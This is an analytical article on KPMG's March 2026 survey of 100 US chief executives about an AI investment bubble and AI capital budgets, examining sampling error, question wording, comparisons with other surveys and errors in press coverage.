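# The March 2026 KPMG survey of US chief executives on the AI bubble and AI investment

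## What KPMG asked and what the chief executives answered

The 2026 KPMG US CEO Outlook Pulse Survey polled 100 chief executives of large American companies. KPMG US, an accounting and advisory firm, published it on 10 March 2026. The questions covered tariffs, takeovers, cybersecurity, staffing and artificial intelligence, but the press focused mainly on one contrast. *CEOs Say Yeah, AI Might Be a Bubble*, Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, reported that "a full quarter" of the executives believed an AI spending bubble was under way, and that 80% planned to invest heavily in the technology anyway. Wilkins drew on Business Insider, which had spoken to KPMG's chief executive. TechSpot, another technology site, drew on the same source and also reported that one in four believed in a bubble. It worded the second figure more exactly, saying that almost 80% of the chief executives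 would put at least 5% of their capital budgets into AI in 2026.

In its press release, *U.S. CEOs Sustain AI Investments and Pursue M&A Amidst Subdued Confidence* (2026), KPMG reported "nearly 80% spending at least 5% of their total capital budget on AI", with 41% spending at least 10%. KPMG also wrote that one in four chief executives "believe there is an AI investment bubble", but that these same executives "have adapted their approach or don't see it affecting their commitment to AI". Most retellings left out the second half of that sentence.

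KPMG's (2026) slides of the survey results repeat the bubble sentence word for word. They omit the phrase "nearly 80%" and give only the budget bands it is based on. KPMG printed full tables of answers for nine questions, but not for the bubble or budget questions, so the public has KPMG's summary of those answers and not the exact wording of the questions.

### The firm and the people it asked

KPMG is one of the Big Four accounting and consulting networks, along with Deloitte, EY and PwC. Its worldwide revenue was $39.8 billion in the year to September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Posts 5% Global Growth Boosted by Tax, Managed Services* (2025). The network consists of legally separate national firms, and the American one, KPMG LLP, ran the March survey. The firm audits companies' accounts, handles their taxes and sells them advice, including on how to change their businesses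 with new technology.

Tim Walsh, who supplied most of the commentary on the results, has been chair and chief executive of KPMG US since 1 July 2025. When KPMG (2025) announced his election to the five-year post, he had worked there for more than 33 years and was running its US audit operations. KPMG (2026) announced that he would also chair its Americas region from 1 July 2026.

All 100 respondents led companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and more than a third led companies with more than $10 billion. KPMG collected their answers between 26 January and 17 February 2026, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*. KPMG did not explain in the release or the slides how it chose the respondents or which industries they came from.

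KPMG also runs a larger yearly survey, and the 2026 edition is easy to confuse with this one. KPMG published it on 15 October 2026, after surveying 400 US chief executives. Nearly four in five called AI a top investment priority for the next three years, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026). The March figure is also just under 80%, but it is about shares of a budget.

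### Bubbles, budgets and returns

An AI bubble exists when share prices or spending on AI are well above what eventual earnings can justify, making a sharp fall likely. The usual comparison is with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, when investors bid up the shares of almost any company with an internet business, including many that had never made a profit, because they expected the internet to transform commerce. The internet did transform commerce, but much of the profit came years later and went to other companies. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy in technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value.

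So a bubble can form around a technology that works. Axios' *In Davos, the AI bubble is always someone else's problem* (2026), a report from the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland, makes the same point. It says that mood has some effect on when a boom ends, but that busts happen mainly because companies have invested too much, too soon, to earn a reasonable return. That makes a bubble hard to identify while it is happening, since nobody yet knows the earnings. In *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, Adrian and Gourinchas (2026), two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that any overvaluation of the broad US share index was only about half that of the dot-com years, because companies' earnings were much stronger. But they also pointed out that the total value of US shares had risen from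 132% of the country's yearly output in 2001 to 226%, and that companies were paying for more of the expansion with debt.

A capital budget is the money a company sets aside in a year for long-lived assets such as equipment, buildings and software. It normally covers a server that the company buys outright. It does not cover running costs, such as wages, electricity and, usually, a monthly chatbot subscription.

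Return on investment, or ROI, is the gain from an investment, less its cost, as a share of its cost:

ROI = (gain − cost) / cost

In the March survey, 57% of chief executives said their organisations had adapted their existing measures of return on investment (ROI) over the past 12 months to better capture the value of AI. A company that spends $10 million on an AI system and gains $12 million from it has an ROI of 20%. The cost is usually easy to find in the accounts, but companies are still working out how to measure the gain, which may include hours saved by employees or customers who did not leave.

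Whether a company sells AI or buys it also matters. AI suppliers sell AI or what it runs on: they are model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, chip makers, and builders of data centres, the warehouses of computers where AI models run. AI buyers are companies in any industry that pay to use AI in their own business, such as an insurer that pays for a system to sort claims. Most chief executives in a cross-industry survey run AI buyers. Some companies are both suppliers and buyers. Abhijit Dubey, chief executive of the technology company NTT Data, told Axios at Davos that his firm could see both sides because it builds data centres and provides technology services to large companies. He said data centre construction was running ahead of companies' use of AI.

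### The results

The table gives the answers from the March survey that bear most directly on AI and money.

| Subject | Answer | Share of chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the 2026 capital budget going to AI | 5–10% | 37% |
| | 11–20% | 35% |
| | 21–30% | 6% |
| AI bubble | There is an AI investment bubble, but they have adapted their approach or see no effect on their commitment to AI | One in four |
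| Hype | Generative AI may have been overhyped in the past year, but its impact over the next 5–10 years is probably underhyped | 77% |
| Aims of AI spending | Training their workforce | 61% |
| | Faster innovation | 53% |
| | Embedding AI in operations and everyday work | 52% |
| Confidence in growth over the next year | Their own company | 83% |
| | The US economy | 55% |

The three budget bands add up to 78%, which KPMG describes as "nearly 80%". The percentages for the aims add up to well over 100%, so chief executives could evidently name more than one. In the row on hype, generative AI means systems that produce text, images or computer code, such as ChatGPT.

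Of the 100 chief executives, 83% were confident in their own company's growth, 17% were neutral and none lacked confidence. On growth in the US economy, 32% were neutral and 13% were not confident, and the figures for the world economy were slightly worse. TechSpot noted that the chief executives had answered before the US bombing of Iran, which began after the survey ended and before it was published.

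KPMG also asked whether the market offered enough certainty for significant investment decisions in general, not only in AI. Just over half (52%) said it did. Another 28% saw too little certainty but said this did not affect their ability to decide, while the remaining 20% said it did. In the short term, 52% ranked policy uncertainty (tariffs, interest rates and regulation) as the main pressure driving their decisions. Over a three-year horizon, 60% named the pace of AI innovation and the management of its risks as the top factor in their organisation's prosperity.

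Among the chief executives, 67% were raising their spending on cybersecurity, and 41% said their companies were using AI to manage compliance with trade rules. More than half (55%) expected to hire more people in the coming year as a direct result of AI, while 9% expected AI to lead to job cuts. However, 61% worried about finding the technical AI staff they needed. Asked about their generative AI investments so far, 64% said the returns and value matched expectations.

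Walsh said in the release that chief executives might worry a little about the economy or "a so-called AI bubble", but that they saw AI as "a required investment", not a discretionary one. He also said that companies were using AI heavily but that the value they got from it lagged behind.

### The mood in early 2026

In early February, while KPMG was still collecting replies, the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reached a total of about $650 billion, most of it for data centres and the equipment inside them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The same four companies had spent $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By comparison, all US businesses together were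 investing in buildings, machinery and software at an annual rate of $4.3 trillion. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion. Alphabet planned to spend nearly $185 billion, about double its 2025 figure, according to Angelo's *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (2026).

These are AI suppliers, and the public warnings of a bubble were mostly about them. In January the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) listed disappointment with AI among the main risks to the world economy. The IMF warned that if productivity gains were smaller than investors hoped, technology investment could drop sharply and share prices could fall for a long time. It expected that companies in other industries would also spend less on adopting AI, so the downturn would involve AI buyers as well as suppliers. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with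 tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth by 0.4%.

Professional investors were both uneasy and optimistic. On 17 February, the last day of KPMG's polling, Bank of America published its monthly survey of fund managers, which covered 162 people in charge of $440 billion. Masoni (2026) reported in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* that a record proportion of them said companies were spending too aggressively. An AI bubble again topped their list of "tail risks", unlikely events that would do great damage. Yet they still held more stocks than usual, and their hopes for a global boom were the highest in four years.

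At Davos in January, many executives agreed that there might be a bubble but thought the danger lay with other companies. Google Cloud's chief executive said Google could spread its costs over advertising, subscriptions and cloud customers. An executive at the software company SAP said it spent little on infrastructure and benefited from what its partners built. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most exposed. But Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, expected a correction to pull down the whole stock market, including Snowflake. According to Raconteur, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would be a sign of a bubble if people talked only about technology firms and the story was "purely supply-side". By that test, whether there is a bubble depends on whether buyers get something for their money.

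Many chief executives could not yet show a return on AI. KPMG's rival PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories in the autumn of 2025, and 56% reported no significant financial benefit from AI so far. Only 12% had seen both lower costs and higher revenue, according to PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Davos Crowd Focuses on AI Returns After Year of Heavy Investment* (2026) reports that discussion at Davos had shifted from the need for huge investment in AI a year earlier to proving the payoff, and that one host declared 2026 the "year of AI ROI". Discussing the March survey with Axios, Walsh said most companies were "not actually realizing nor can they see the return on investment" of the AI they were using, partly because it takes time to change how a company has worked for many years.

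## How much the one-in-four figure can bear

About 25 of the 100 chief executives surveyed gave the answer that KPMG reported as "one in four". A different 100 would probably have given a different total, and statisticians have a standard way to estimate how different it could be.

### Sampling error

Even if KPMG had picked its respondents at random from everyone who runs a large American company, the share of believers among them would differ a little from the true share by chance. A confidence interval shows how large that difference might be by giving the range of true values compatible with the sample's result. At the usual 95% level, about 95 of every 100 samples will produce an interval that contains the true value.

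The Wilson method, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, tries out every possible true share and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the sample. If the true share is p and the sample has n people, the sample's share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard deviations of p. For 25 believers among 100 people, the method therefore keeps every p that meets this condition:

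|0.25 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

A true share of 30% passes, because the right-hand side comes to 0.09 and the distance from 25% is only 0.05. A true share of 40% fails, because the right-hand side is still only about 0.10 and the distance is 0.15. The ends of the interval are the two values of p at which both sides are equal. Writing s for the sample's share and z for 1.96, the solution is:

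centre = (s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)

With s = 0.25 and n = 100, the centre is 0.259 and the half-width is 0.084, so the interval runs from about 18% to 34%. The true share behind the "full quarter" in Wilkins's article could be closer to one in six or one in three. For the 78 of the 100 chief executives who fall in the published budget bands, the same formula gives an interval of about 69% to 85%.

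The rough contrast in the headlines holds even at the unfavourable ends of both intervals, where only about a third of chief executives would give the bubble answer and more than two thirds would plan to put at least 5% of their capital budgets into AI. The sample is too small for finer comparisons. If KPMG put the same question to another 100 people and got 33%, the rise could easily be luck. A sample of 400, the size of the October survey, would narrow the interval around 25% to between 21% and 29%.

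KPMG did not break down AI spending for the 25 chief executives who gave the bubble answer. Of the 100 respondents, 78 were in the budget bands, so the two groups must share at least three members and could share all 25. Even with a breakdown, an estimate from 25 people would be imprecise. If they had split evenly on whether to raise AI spending, the interval would run from about 32% to 68%.

Some other percentages in the release seem to come from small groups, though KPMG does not mark them as such. For example, chief executives planned to fill gaps in cybersecurity talent by training existing staff (58%), hiring (19%), paying outside providers (14%) and using AI (8%). These shares add up to 99%, but they would add up to 100% if all 100 chief executives had answered. They fit a group of 36 people divided into 21, 7, 5 and 3, and 36 is the number of chief executives who were worried about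 hiring cybersecurity staff. The matching table on technical AI staff fits a group of 61 in the same way. So the 58% was probably 21 people, with an interval from about 42% to 73%. "One in four CEOs" most naturally means 25 of the full 100, but KPMG does not give the base for that figure either.

### Who answered and who asked

All these intervals assume a random sample, and KPMG gives no reason to think it had one. It did not say how it found the chief executives, how many others declined, or whether it weighted the answers. Weighting counts some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as company size or industry.

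Refusals to take part could distort the figure more than chance. For example, 40% of all chief executives of large companies might believe in an AI bubble but be half as willing as the rest to fill in a consulting firm's survey. If KPMG had invited 1,000 people, and 10% of the 400 believers and 20% of the 600 others had replied, it would have received 40 answers from believers and 120 from the rest. Believers would make up 25% of the sample instead of 40%. A sample ten times as large would give the same wrong figure, with a much narrower margin of error. The survey could also overstate belief in a bubble, if believers were more willing than the rest to reply.

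More than a third of the respondents led companies with revenue above $10 billion, but companies that big make up a much smaller share of American companies above the survey's $500 million threshold. Without weighting, the results lean towards the largest companies. KPMG may also have recruited among its own clients, who would be easier to reach, in which case the results would also lean towards companies that already pay for advice.

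KPMG sells advice on AI, so it gains if chief executives come to see AI spending as unavoidable. Walsh's phrase in the release, "a required investment", encourages that view. In an October interview with *Fortune*, he described the risk of cyberattack on companies' decades-old computer systems as "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm (Lichtenberg, 2026, *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*).

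Sponsors more often influence surveys by choosing which questions to ask and which results to promote than by tampering with answers, and there is no sign that KPMG tampered with any. KPMG announced at the top of the March release that chief executives saw AI's disruptive impact as "underhyped". The bubble result appears once, as the last item in the list of AI findings, and KPMG left it out of both its "key findings" and its question-and-answer summary. Still, KPMG did publish the result, and Walsh volunteered to Axios that most companies could not yet see a return on their AI, a remark unlikely to help sell AI.

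Walsh does not take such percentages too literally. The Fortune interview also covered the October survey, in which KPMG asked 400 chief executives how AI was changing their workforce plans for the next two to five years. Lichtenberg reported that 53% planned cuts in some areas, up from 35% a year earlier, yet 79% were hiring people with AI and technology skills, up from 64%. The shares redesigning jobs (86%) and retraining promising staff (83%) had also risen. Asked how all four could go up together, Walsh replied, "You've got to discount the percentages." He added that he agreed with all of it "directionally".

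He was talking about workforce plans, not about the bubble or the March survey. Sampling error cannot explain his discount, because a result of 53% among 400 people has an interval of about 48% to 58%, well above 35%. He seems to have meant that the direction of such answers is more useful than their exact size. That advice is hard to apply to the one-in-four figure, because seeing a direction requires two readings and KPMG published no earlier one.

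### Two claims in one answer

KPMG's one-in-four figure counts only chief executives who believed there was a bubble and who also either had adapted their approach or saw no effect on their commitment to AI. Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled when it joins two claims, so that one answer cannot show which of them the respondent accepts. The published result has this problem, but it is unclear whether the question did. The chief executives may have seen both claims in a single statement, or KPMG may have offered several statements and later added together the responses to two of them.

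Either way, the 25% may leave out some chief executives who believed there was a bubble. KPMG's description would not fit one who had pulled out of AI because of the bubble, or one who had not decided what to do about it. Both would be counted in the other 75%, along with people who saw no bubble and people with no opinion. The 25% is therefore a minimum for the share of respondents who believed there was a bubble.

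KPMG published all three answers to the survey's question on market certainty, and they give an idea of how much this can matter. Of the chief executives, 28% saw too little certainty but could still decide on investments, and another 20% saw too little and were held back. If KPMG had published only the 28%, in a sentence like the one about the bubble, readers would have missed about two fifths of the 48% who saw too little certainty.

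We can roughly cap the number of bubble believers the survey missed. A company that had given up on AI is unlikely to put 5% or more of its capital budget into it, so the believers who had withdrawn must be among the 22 chief executives outside the published budget bands. If all 22 were such believers, 47% of respondents would believe in a bubble, nearly double the headline figure, and nothing KPMG published would contradict that. This is an extreme case, and it ignores believers who were merely undecided.

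Another difficulty is the word "adapted", which could describe a company that now rents computing power by the month instead of signing a five-year contract, one that expects each AI project to pay for itself sooner, or one that has halved its AI budget. KPMG's "or" groups these companies with those that have changed nothing, so the published sentence doesn't show whether the 25 were mostly carrying on as before or mostly being more careful.

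Wilkins called the survey's findings a contradiction. Much of the contradiction comes from how KPMG defined the group, which excluded chief executives who believed in a bubble and had stopped investing in AI. KPMG did not report how many chief executives were put off AI by their belief in a bubble, so the survey cannot show that the belief has no such effect.

KPMG's result on hype has the same flaw. The 77% who agreed with the statement were agreeing to two separate opinions, one about the past year and one about the next five to ten years. Someone who thinks that AI was overhyped last year and still is, or that it has been underhyped all along, could not agree with the whole statement. The hedges "may have been" and "likely to be" also make it easy to agree without holding a firm view on either half.

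The statement can also support opposite headlines. In its question-and-answer summary, KPMG reduced it to 77% believing that generative AI's long-term impact is underhyped. A critic could have written with equal justification that 77% of chief executives thought AI might have been overhyped. As with the bubble result, KPMG left the statement out of its tables of full answers, so readers cannot see what the other 23% thought.

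### What other surveys found

Several other surveys asked business leaders or investors about an AI bubble. Yale University's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled guests at a summit, and two of its members, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), described the result in *Dizzying deal delirium*. The consulting and technology company Accenture covered the subject in its recurring survey of executives, first in *Pulse of Change* (2026) and then in a later edition. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports the November results of Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers.

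| Survey | When asked | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, from Sonnenfeld and Henriques | June 2025 | Chief executives at a summit of more than 150 | AI hype has led to overinvestment | 40% |
| KPMG | January–February 2026 | 100 US chief executives, company revenue above $500 million | There is an AI investment bubble, but they have adapted or see no effect on their commitment | One in four |
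| Accenture | April–June 2026 | 3,000 top executives in 20 countries, company revenue above $500 million | A "significant" bubble exists | 10% |
| Same edition, from Accenture's later report | April–June 2026 | The same | They see signs of an AI bubble | 51% |
| Accenture | July–August 2026 | 3,000 top executives in 21 countries, company revenue above $300 million | They see signs of an AI bubble | 32% |
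| Bank of America, from EconoTimes | November 2026 | Fund managers | An AI bubble is the top "tail risk" | 34% |

Human Resources Director's *Leaders keep betting on AI even amid bubble fears* (2026) reported that 52% of executives in an Accenture survey would continue to invest even if a bubble burst, "with only 10% of them" believing that such a bubble existed. Read literally, that means a tenth of the 52%, or about 156 people. But Accenture listed the two figures side by side among its findings on senior leaders, so the 10% is almost certainly a share of all 3,000 respondents, or about 300 people. The respondents included heads of finance, marketing, technology and human resources, among others, as well as chief executives.

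The article also dropped the word "significant", which can greatly change the result. In its later edition, Accenture reported that 32% of leaders saw signs of an AI bubble, "down from 51% in July". July must mean the edition published on 26 July, because the later edition also has 25% of leaders reporting widespread value from AI, up two points "since July", and the 26 July edition has 23%. So 51% of the July respondents saw signs of a bubble, about five times the 10% of the same respondents who believed in a significant one.

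Accenture's 52% is also hard to interpret. Accenture asked insurance executives what they would do if the bubble burst, and the trade site AI News published the answer choices. Of these executives, 6% would cut AI investment by 20% or more, 22% would cut it by less, 24% would change nothing, 40% would raise it by up to 20%, and 7% would raise it further. AI News combined the last two groups and reported that 47% would spend more. In an earlier edition of the survey, for which Accenture questioned 3,650 executives in November and December 2025, 46% said they would increase investment even if a bubble burst, according to CIO Dive. In the latest edition, 49% would "keep increasing" it.

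So the 52% who would "continue to invest" were probably those who would invest more, and Accenture seems to have left out everyone who would hold spending steady. Counting those people would make a big difference, raising the share among the insurers from 47% to 71%. The question was also hypothetical, and nobody had to believe in a bubble to answer it, so the answers cannot confirm or contradict what KPMG reported about people who think a bubble already exists.

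The Yale poll has the highest share among chief executives alone, and its method is the least clear. Sonnenfeld and Henriques report how many people attended the summit but not how many voted. If the voters were a random sample of 150 people, the interval around 40% would run from about 33% to 48%, which barely overlaps with KPMG's 18% to 34%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the guests, who included venture capitalists, technology founders and partners in consulting firms, were not a random sample of chief executives.

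The vote was also about something milder than a bubble. A chief executive can think that hype has led to some overinvestment without expecting a crash. Sonnenfeld and Henriques wrote that the 40% believed "a correction to be imminent", which goes well beyond the question as they described it. Their article was about how the AI bubble would burst, so any slant they had was the opposite of KPMG's. The 60% and 40% shares also include no one who was unsure, and a poll without a "don't know" option makes unsure people pick a side.

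Bank of America's 34% measures something different again, the share of fund managers who named an AI bubble as the tail risk that worries them most. A manager who is sure that AI shares are in a bubble may worry more about government debt, while one who doubts it may still name a bubble because the damage would be so great. EconoTimes also points out that the answers capture managers' views and do not establish that a bubble exists.

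The share also depends on what else is on the list. *Bank of America* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the share choosing the AI bubble rose from 23% in October to 34% in November. Only 13% chose a disorderly rise in bond yields in November, though it had led the list with 31–33% in September and October. Some managers may simply have stopped worrying about bonds. The second most common answer in November was whether cloud companies could carry their growing debts, which is also largely a worry about AI spending.

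A journalist looking for a number to represent investors' doubts about AI could have picked any of several others from the same poll. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026) that 38% of the managers thought companies were overspending on AI. Kommersant reported that 52% expected at least one of the largest technology companies to cut its capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

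### Why the figures differ so much

The date of a survey matters. Fund managers' answers shifted by 11 points in a month, and the answers of executives in Accenture's survey shifted by 19 points in the opposite direction from one edition to the next. With 3,000 people in each edition, sampling error could account for only two or three of those 19 points. But Accenture also lowered its revenue threshold from $500 million to $300 million and added a country, so part of the fall may come from changes in who was surveyed. KPMG's chief executives replied in January and February 2026, and their answers are a poor guide to what the same people would have said in November.

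It is harder to tell how much the type of respondent matters, because no two of these organisations put the same question to different groups at the same time. A difference would not be surprising, since fund managers have to judge what shares are worth, while most chief executives are judging whether a tool is useful to their own company. The closest to a fair comparison is within Accenture's mid-2026 survey, where 7% of European leaders believed in a bubble, according to Outsourcing Today's *Accenture Study*, compared with 10% worldwide. That three-point difference is small compared with the gaps in the table.

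Wording can account for all of the difference between the surveys. In one edition of Accenture's survey, the figures for "significant bubble" and "signs of a bubble" were 41 points apart, a wider gap than between any two of the surveys by KPMG, Yale and Bank of America. The share can be higher still when the question mentions neither AI nor a bubble. In September, *83% of CFOs say U.S. stocks are overvalued* (Estrada, 2026) reported that 83% of chief financial officers considered US stocks overvalued, though they were also growing more optimistic about their own companies.

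KPMG's phrase, "an AI investment bubble", omits both "significant", which would reduce agreement, and "signs of", which would increase it, but the added condition about commitment would lower the figure. That wording should produce a result roughly between Accenture's 10% and 51%.

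## What "keep investing" means in the survey

The word "keep" in the headlines comes from KPMG's wording. The title of its March release says that chief executives "sustain AI investments", and one of its key findings begins with "AI investment continues". The survey question, as KPMG describes it, was only about how organisations were allocating their 2026 capital budgets "for AI initiatives". A single year's allocation cannot show whether a company is continuing, starting or cutting back.

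### From three bands to 80%

KPMG's "nearly 80%" is the sum of the bands for 5–10%, 11–20% and 21–30% of the capital budget (37 + 35 + 6 = 78). Some news reports gave 79% instead, a figure KPMG also used on its own web page, *US CEO Outlook 2026 data highlights* (2026). The figure for companies spending 10% or more is 42% on that page and 41% in the release.

Both figures on the web page are one point above the sums of the published bands. If all 100 chief executives answered, each accounts for exactly one percentage point, so rounding cannot explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that one chief executive reported a share above 30%, and KPMG included that person in the totals but did not list that band.

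KPMG's 41% figure for companies spending "at least 10%" of their capital budget on AI leaves out those spending exactly 10%. KPMG added the upper two bands (35 + 6), but these start at 11%, so a company spending exactly 10% is in the 5–10% band. There may be quite a few such companies, because people who estimate a share tend to pick round numbers. If everyone in the 5–10% band had meant 10%, the true share spending at least 10% would be 78%.

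Based on these bands, the average share of the capital budget going to AI was between about 7% and nearly 14%. The low figure assumes that every company was at the bottom of its band and that the 22 outside the bands spent nothing on AI. The high figure assumes that every company was at the top of its band and that the other 22 were just under 5%. This average counts a company with a $20 million capital budget as much as one with $20 billion, so it doesn't show how much money the companies spend on AI in total.

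KPMG does not break down the remaining fifth. It may include companies that planned to spend 4%, companies that planned to spend nothing and chief executives who did not know. A company in this group could still use AI heavily and pay for almost all of it from its operating budget, so the figure does not show that a fifth of large companies were staying out of AI.

### A level and not a change

The budget question measures AI's share of a company's capital budget in 2026, not how that share has changed. A company that cut the share from 15% in 2025 to 6% in 2026 would count among the 80%, but one that raised it from 1% to 4% would not. A company that first spent money on AI in 2026 would count if it started at 5%, although "keep investing" would be the wrong description.

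Even if KPMG had also asked for the 2025 share, comparing the two years could mislead, because the capital budget changes too. Suppose a company spends $50 million of a $1 billion capital budget on AI, or 5%. If it then delays a new factory and cuts the budget to $600 million, the same $50 million becomes 8.3%, so the share rises by two thirds even though AI spending hasn't changed.

Large companies usually settle their budgets before the year begins, and KPMG asked its questions in late January and February. A chief executive who came to believe in a bubble over the winter might well have reported a budget that the board approved in the autumn. That makes the 80% firmer than a vague intention, but weaker as evidence of what people do once they believe in a bubble.

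The question also includes no dollar amount. A company with revenue of $1 billion might have a capital budget of $50 million. Five percent of that is $2.5 million, or 0.25% of revenue, which is a real commitment but not one that many people would call a bet on the technology.

### What chief executives may have counted

KPMG does not define "capital budget" in the release or the slides. In the strict sense, the term excludes nearly all staff training and most AI subscriptions. Yet training was the most common focus of AI investment in the same survey, at 61%.

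KPMG uses "investment" broadly. In a quarterly survey of business leaders, KPMG (2025) asked how much their organisations planned to invest in generative AI over the next 12 months, and gave "training, technology, compliance, talent" as examples. Of these, only technology fits easily into a capital budget. Chief executives who define AI investment this broadly may have compared all their AI spending with the capital budget, or with some other budget.

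The choice can move a company from one end of the scale to the other. For example, a company with a capital budget of $100 million and running costs of $900 million might plan to spend $3 million on AI servers and software and $9 million on AI subscriptions and training.

| What the chief executive compares | Calculation | Answer | Counted in the 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI equipment and software with the capital budget | 3 / 100 | 3% | No |
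| All AI spending with the capital budget | 12 / 100 | 12% | Yes |
| All AI spending with the whole budget | 12 / 1,000 | 1.2% | No |

Only the first row answers the question as KPMG described it. The mistake in the second row seems the most likely, because chief executives often know the total cost of their company's AI programme better than how the accountants divide it. If many respondents made that mistake, the 80% is too high as a measure of capital spending, though the AI spending it reflects is still real.

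### How many believers are in the 80%

The headlines put two percentages side by side, so readers could assume that the people who believed in a bubble were also the people spending on AI. But the percentages alone guarantee an overlap of only three people (25 + 78 − 100 = 3), or four with the 79% from KPMG's highlights page. If 75% had met the spending threshold, the two groups could have not overlapped at all.

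If only three believers were among the 78 chief executives spending at least 5% of their capital budgets on AI, the minimum possible, the other 22 believers would all be spending less than that, and all 75 of the remaining chief executives would be spending at least that much. Belief in a bubble would then almost always go with low spending. At most, all 25 believers would be among the 78, along with 53 of the other 75 (71%), and believers would be more likely than the rest to spend at least 5%. The headline would have been the same in either case, or if belief and spending were unrelated, which would put about 20 believers in the group.

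The claim that believers kept spending therefore depends on the wording of the bubble result, which covers only those who had adapted their approach or saw no effect on their commitment. That wording makes an overlap of three unlikely, since people who describe themselves as committed to AI are probably spending something on it. But commitment implies no minimum amount, so a chief executive could be fully committed while paying for AI by subscription and putting only 2% of the capital budget into it. Another could have "adapted" by cutting from 15% to 6% and still be over the 5% threshold. KPMG could settle the matter by publishing how many believers and how many others were above and below 5%.

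### How the finding changed in the retelling

Much of the survey's audience read about it in Business Insider. Judging by the extracts in Briefly's *Despite concerns of a bubble, CEOs say they are spending big*, the article kept KPMG's threshold, reporting that nearly 80% of chief executives were allocating "at least 5% of their capital budgets" to AI. The headline called this "spending big", but KPMG had not said whether 5% was big, and nearly half of the 78 chief executives were in the lowest band.

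TechSpot also kept the threshold, but its editor's note added a motive that does not appear in anything KPMG published. The note claimed that for most chief executives it was more important "to be seen spending big" than to be cautious.

In KPMG's release, 36% of chief executives were concerned about having the cybersecurity talent they needed, 37% were neutral and 27% were not concerned. TechSpot wrongly reported that two-thirds were apprehensive, possibly because it confused this result with the 67% who were increasing investment in cybersecurity.

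TechSpot also misreported the figures on jobs. One in five chief executives expected to cut jobs, and 9% of all the chief executives surveyed attributed the cuts to AI. Axios reported the 9% this way, and KPMG's other figures confirm it: 55% expected AI to increase hiring and 36% expected no change, which leaves 9%. TechSpot wrote that "only 9% of those" expecting cuts blamed AI, which would be about 2% of all chief executives, and remarked that the figure seemed "optimistically low". In fact, almost half of those expecting cuts blamed AI, so TechSpot understated the share about fivefold. KPMG is partly to blame, because its question-and-answer summary says that one in five expected reductions, "with only 9% attributing those reductions to AI", which is easy to misread.

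Wilkins, in Futurism, left out the threshold and described the 80% as executives who planned on "pouring money into the tech anyway". The word "anyway" links their spending to the bubble, but the two totals don't establish that link. The headline added that they were doing it "Because All Their Friends Are". KPMG reported no result on imitation, though Wilkins had some support for the idea from a different survey, by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), in which some executives cited pressure or a fear of falling behind.

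The same article has the most obvious numerical error in the coverage. Wilkins wrote that the average company in the BCG survey planned to double its AI spending, "up from the $37 billion spent on AI in 2025". BCG's *As AI investments surge CEOs take the lead* reports the doubling as a share of revenue, from 0.8% to about 1.7%. If $37 billion were 0.8% of revenue, the average company would have revenue of about $4.6 trillion, far more than any company has. The $37 billion was presumably a total for many companies.

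Later versions moved further from KPMG's findings. People Matters' *Despite economic uncertainty US CEOs say they are spending heavily on AI* put the results under the heading "AI spending accelerates", which presents a level of spending as an increase. The headline of Yahoo Finance's *Nearly 80% Of CEOs Are Pouring Billions Into AI This Year* (2026) added an amount of money, though the release has no dollar figures for AI. A company putting 5% of its capital budget into AI would need a capital budget of $20 billion to spend $1 billion on it. Yahoo Finance also merged two separate questions by listing employee training among the things that the 5% of capital expenditure would pay for. It reported that the CEOs who believed there was a bubble did not see it affecting their approach, although KPMG's group includes those who had adapted theirs.

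None of these writers invented the survey's main numbers. Most of the distortion came from short connecting words and headlines, which is also where KPMG's own use of "sustain" and "continues" affected how the results read.

### Other measures of what companies intended

KPMG had asked about AI budgets before, with very different results. Its *Global CEO Outlook Survey* (2025) questioned 1,350 chief executives in 11 countries between 5 August and 10 September 2025 and found that 69% were putting 10–20% of their budgets into AI. *Global CEOs double down on AI* (2025) describes this as a plan for the next 12 months. Elsewhere in its account of the survey, KPMG wrote that the 69% were allocating "up to a fifth" of their budgets, which could also describe a company spending 1%.

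The sample included 400 Americans, and KPMG (2025) published their answers separately. Again, 69% expected to spend 10–20% of the budget on AI. Another 10% expected to spend 20–30%, 2% expected 30–40%, and 19% expected less than 10%. So 81% of American chief executives planned to spend at least 10%, compared with 41% in the March survey about six months later.

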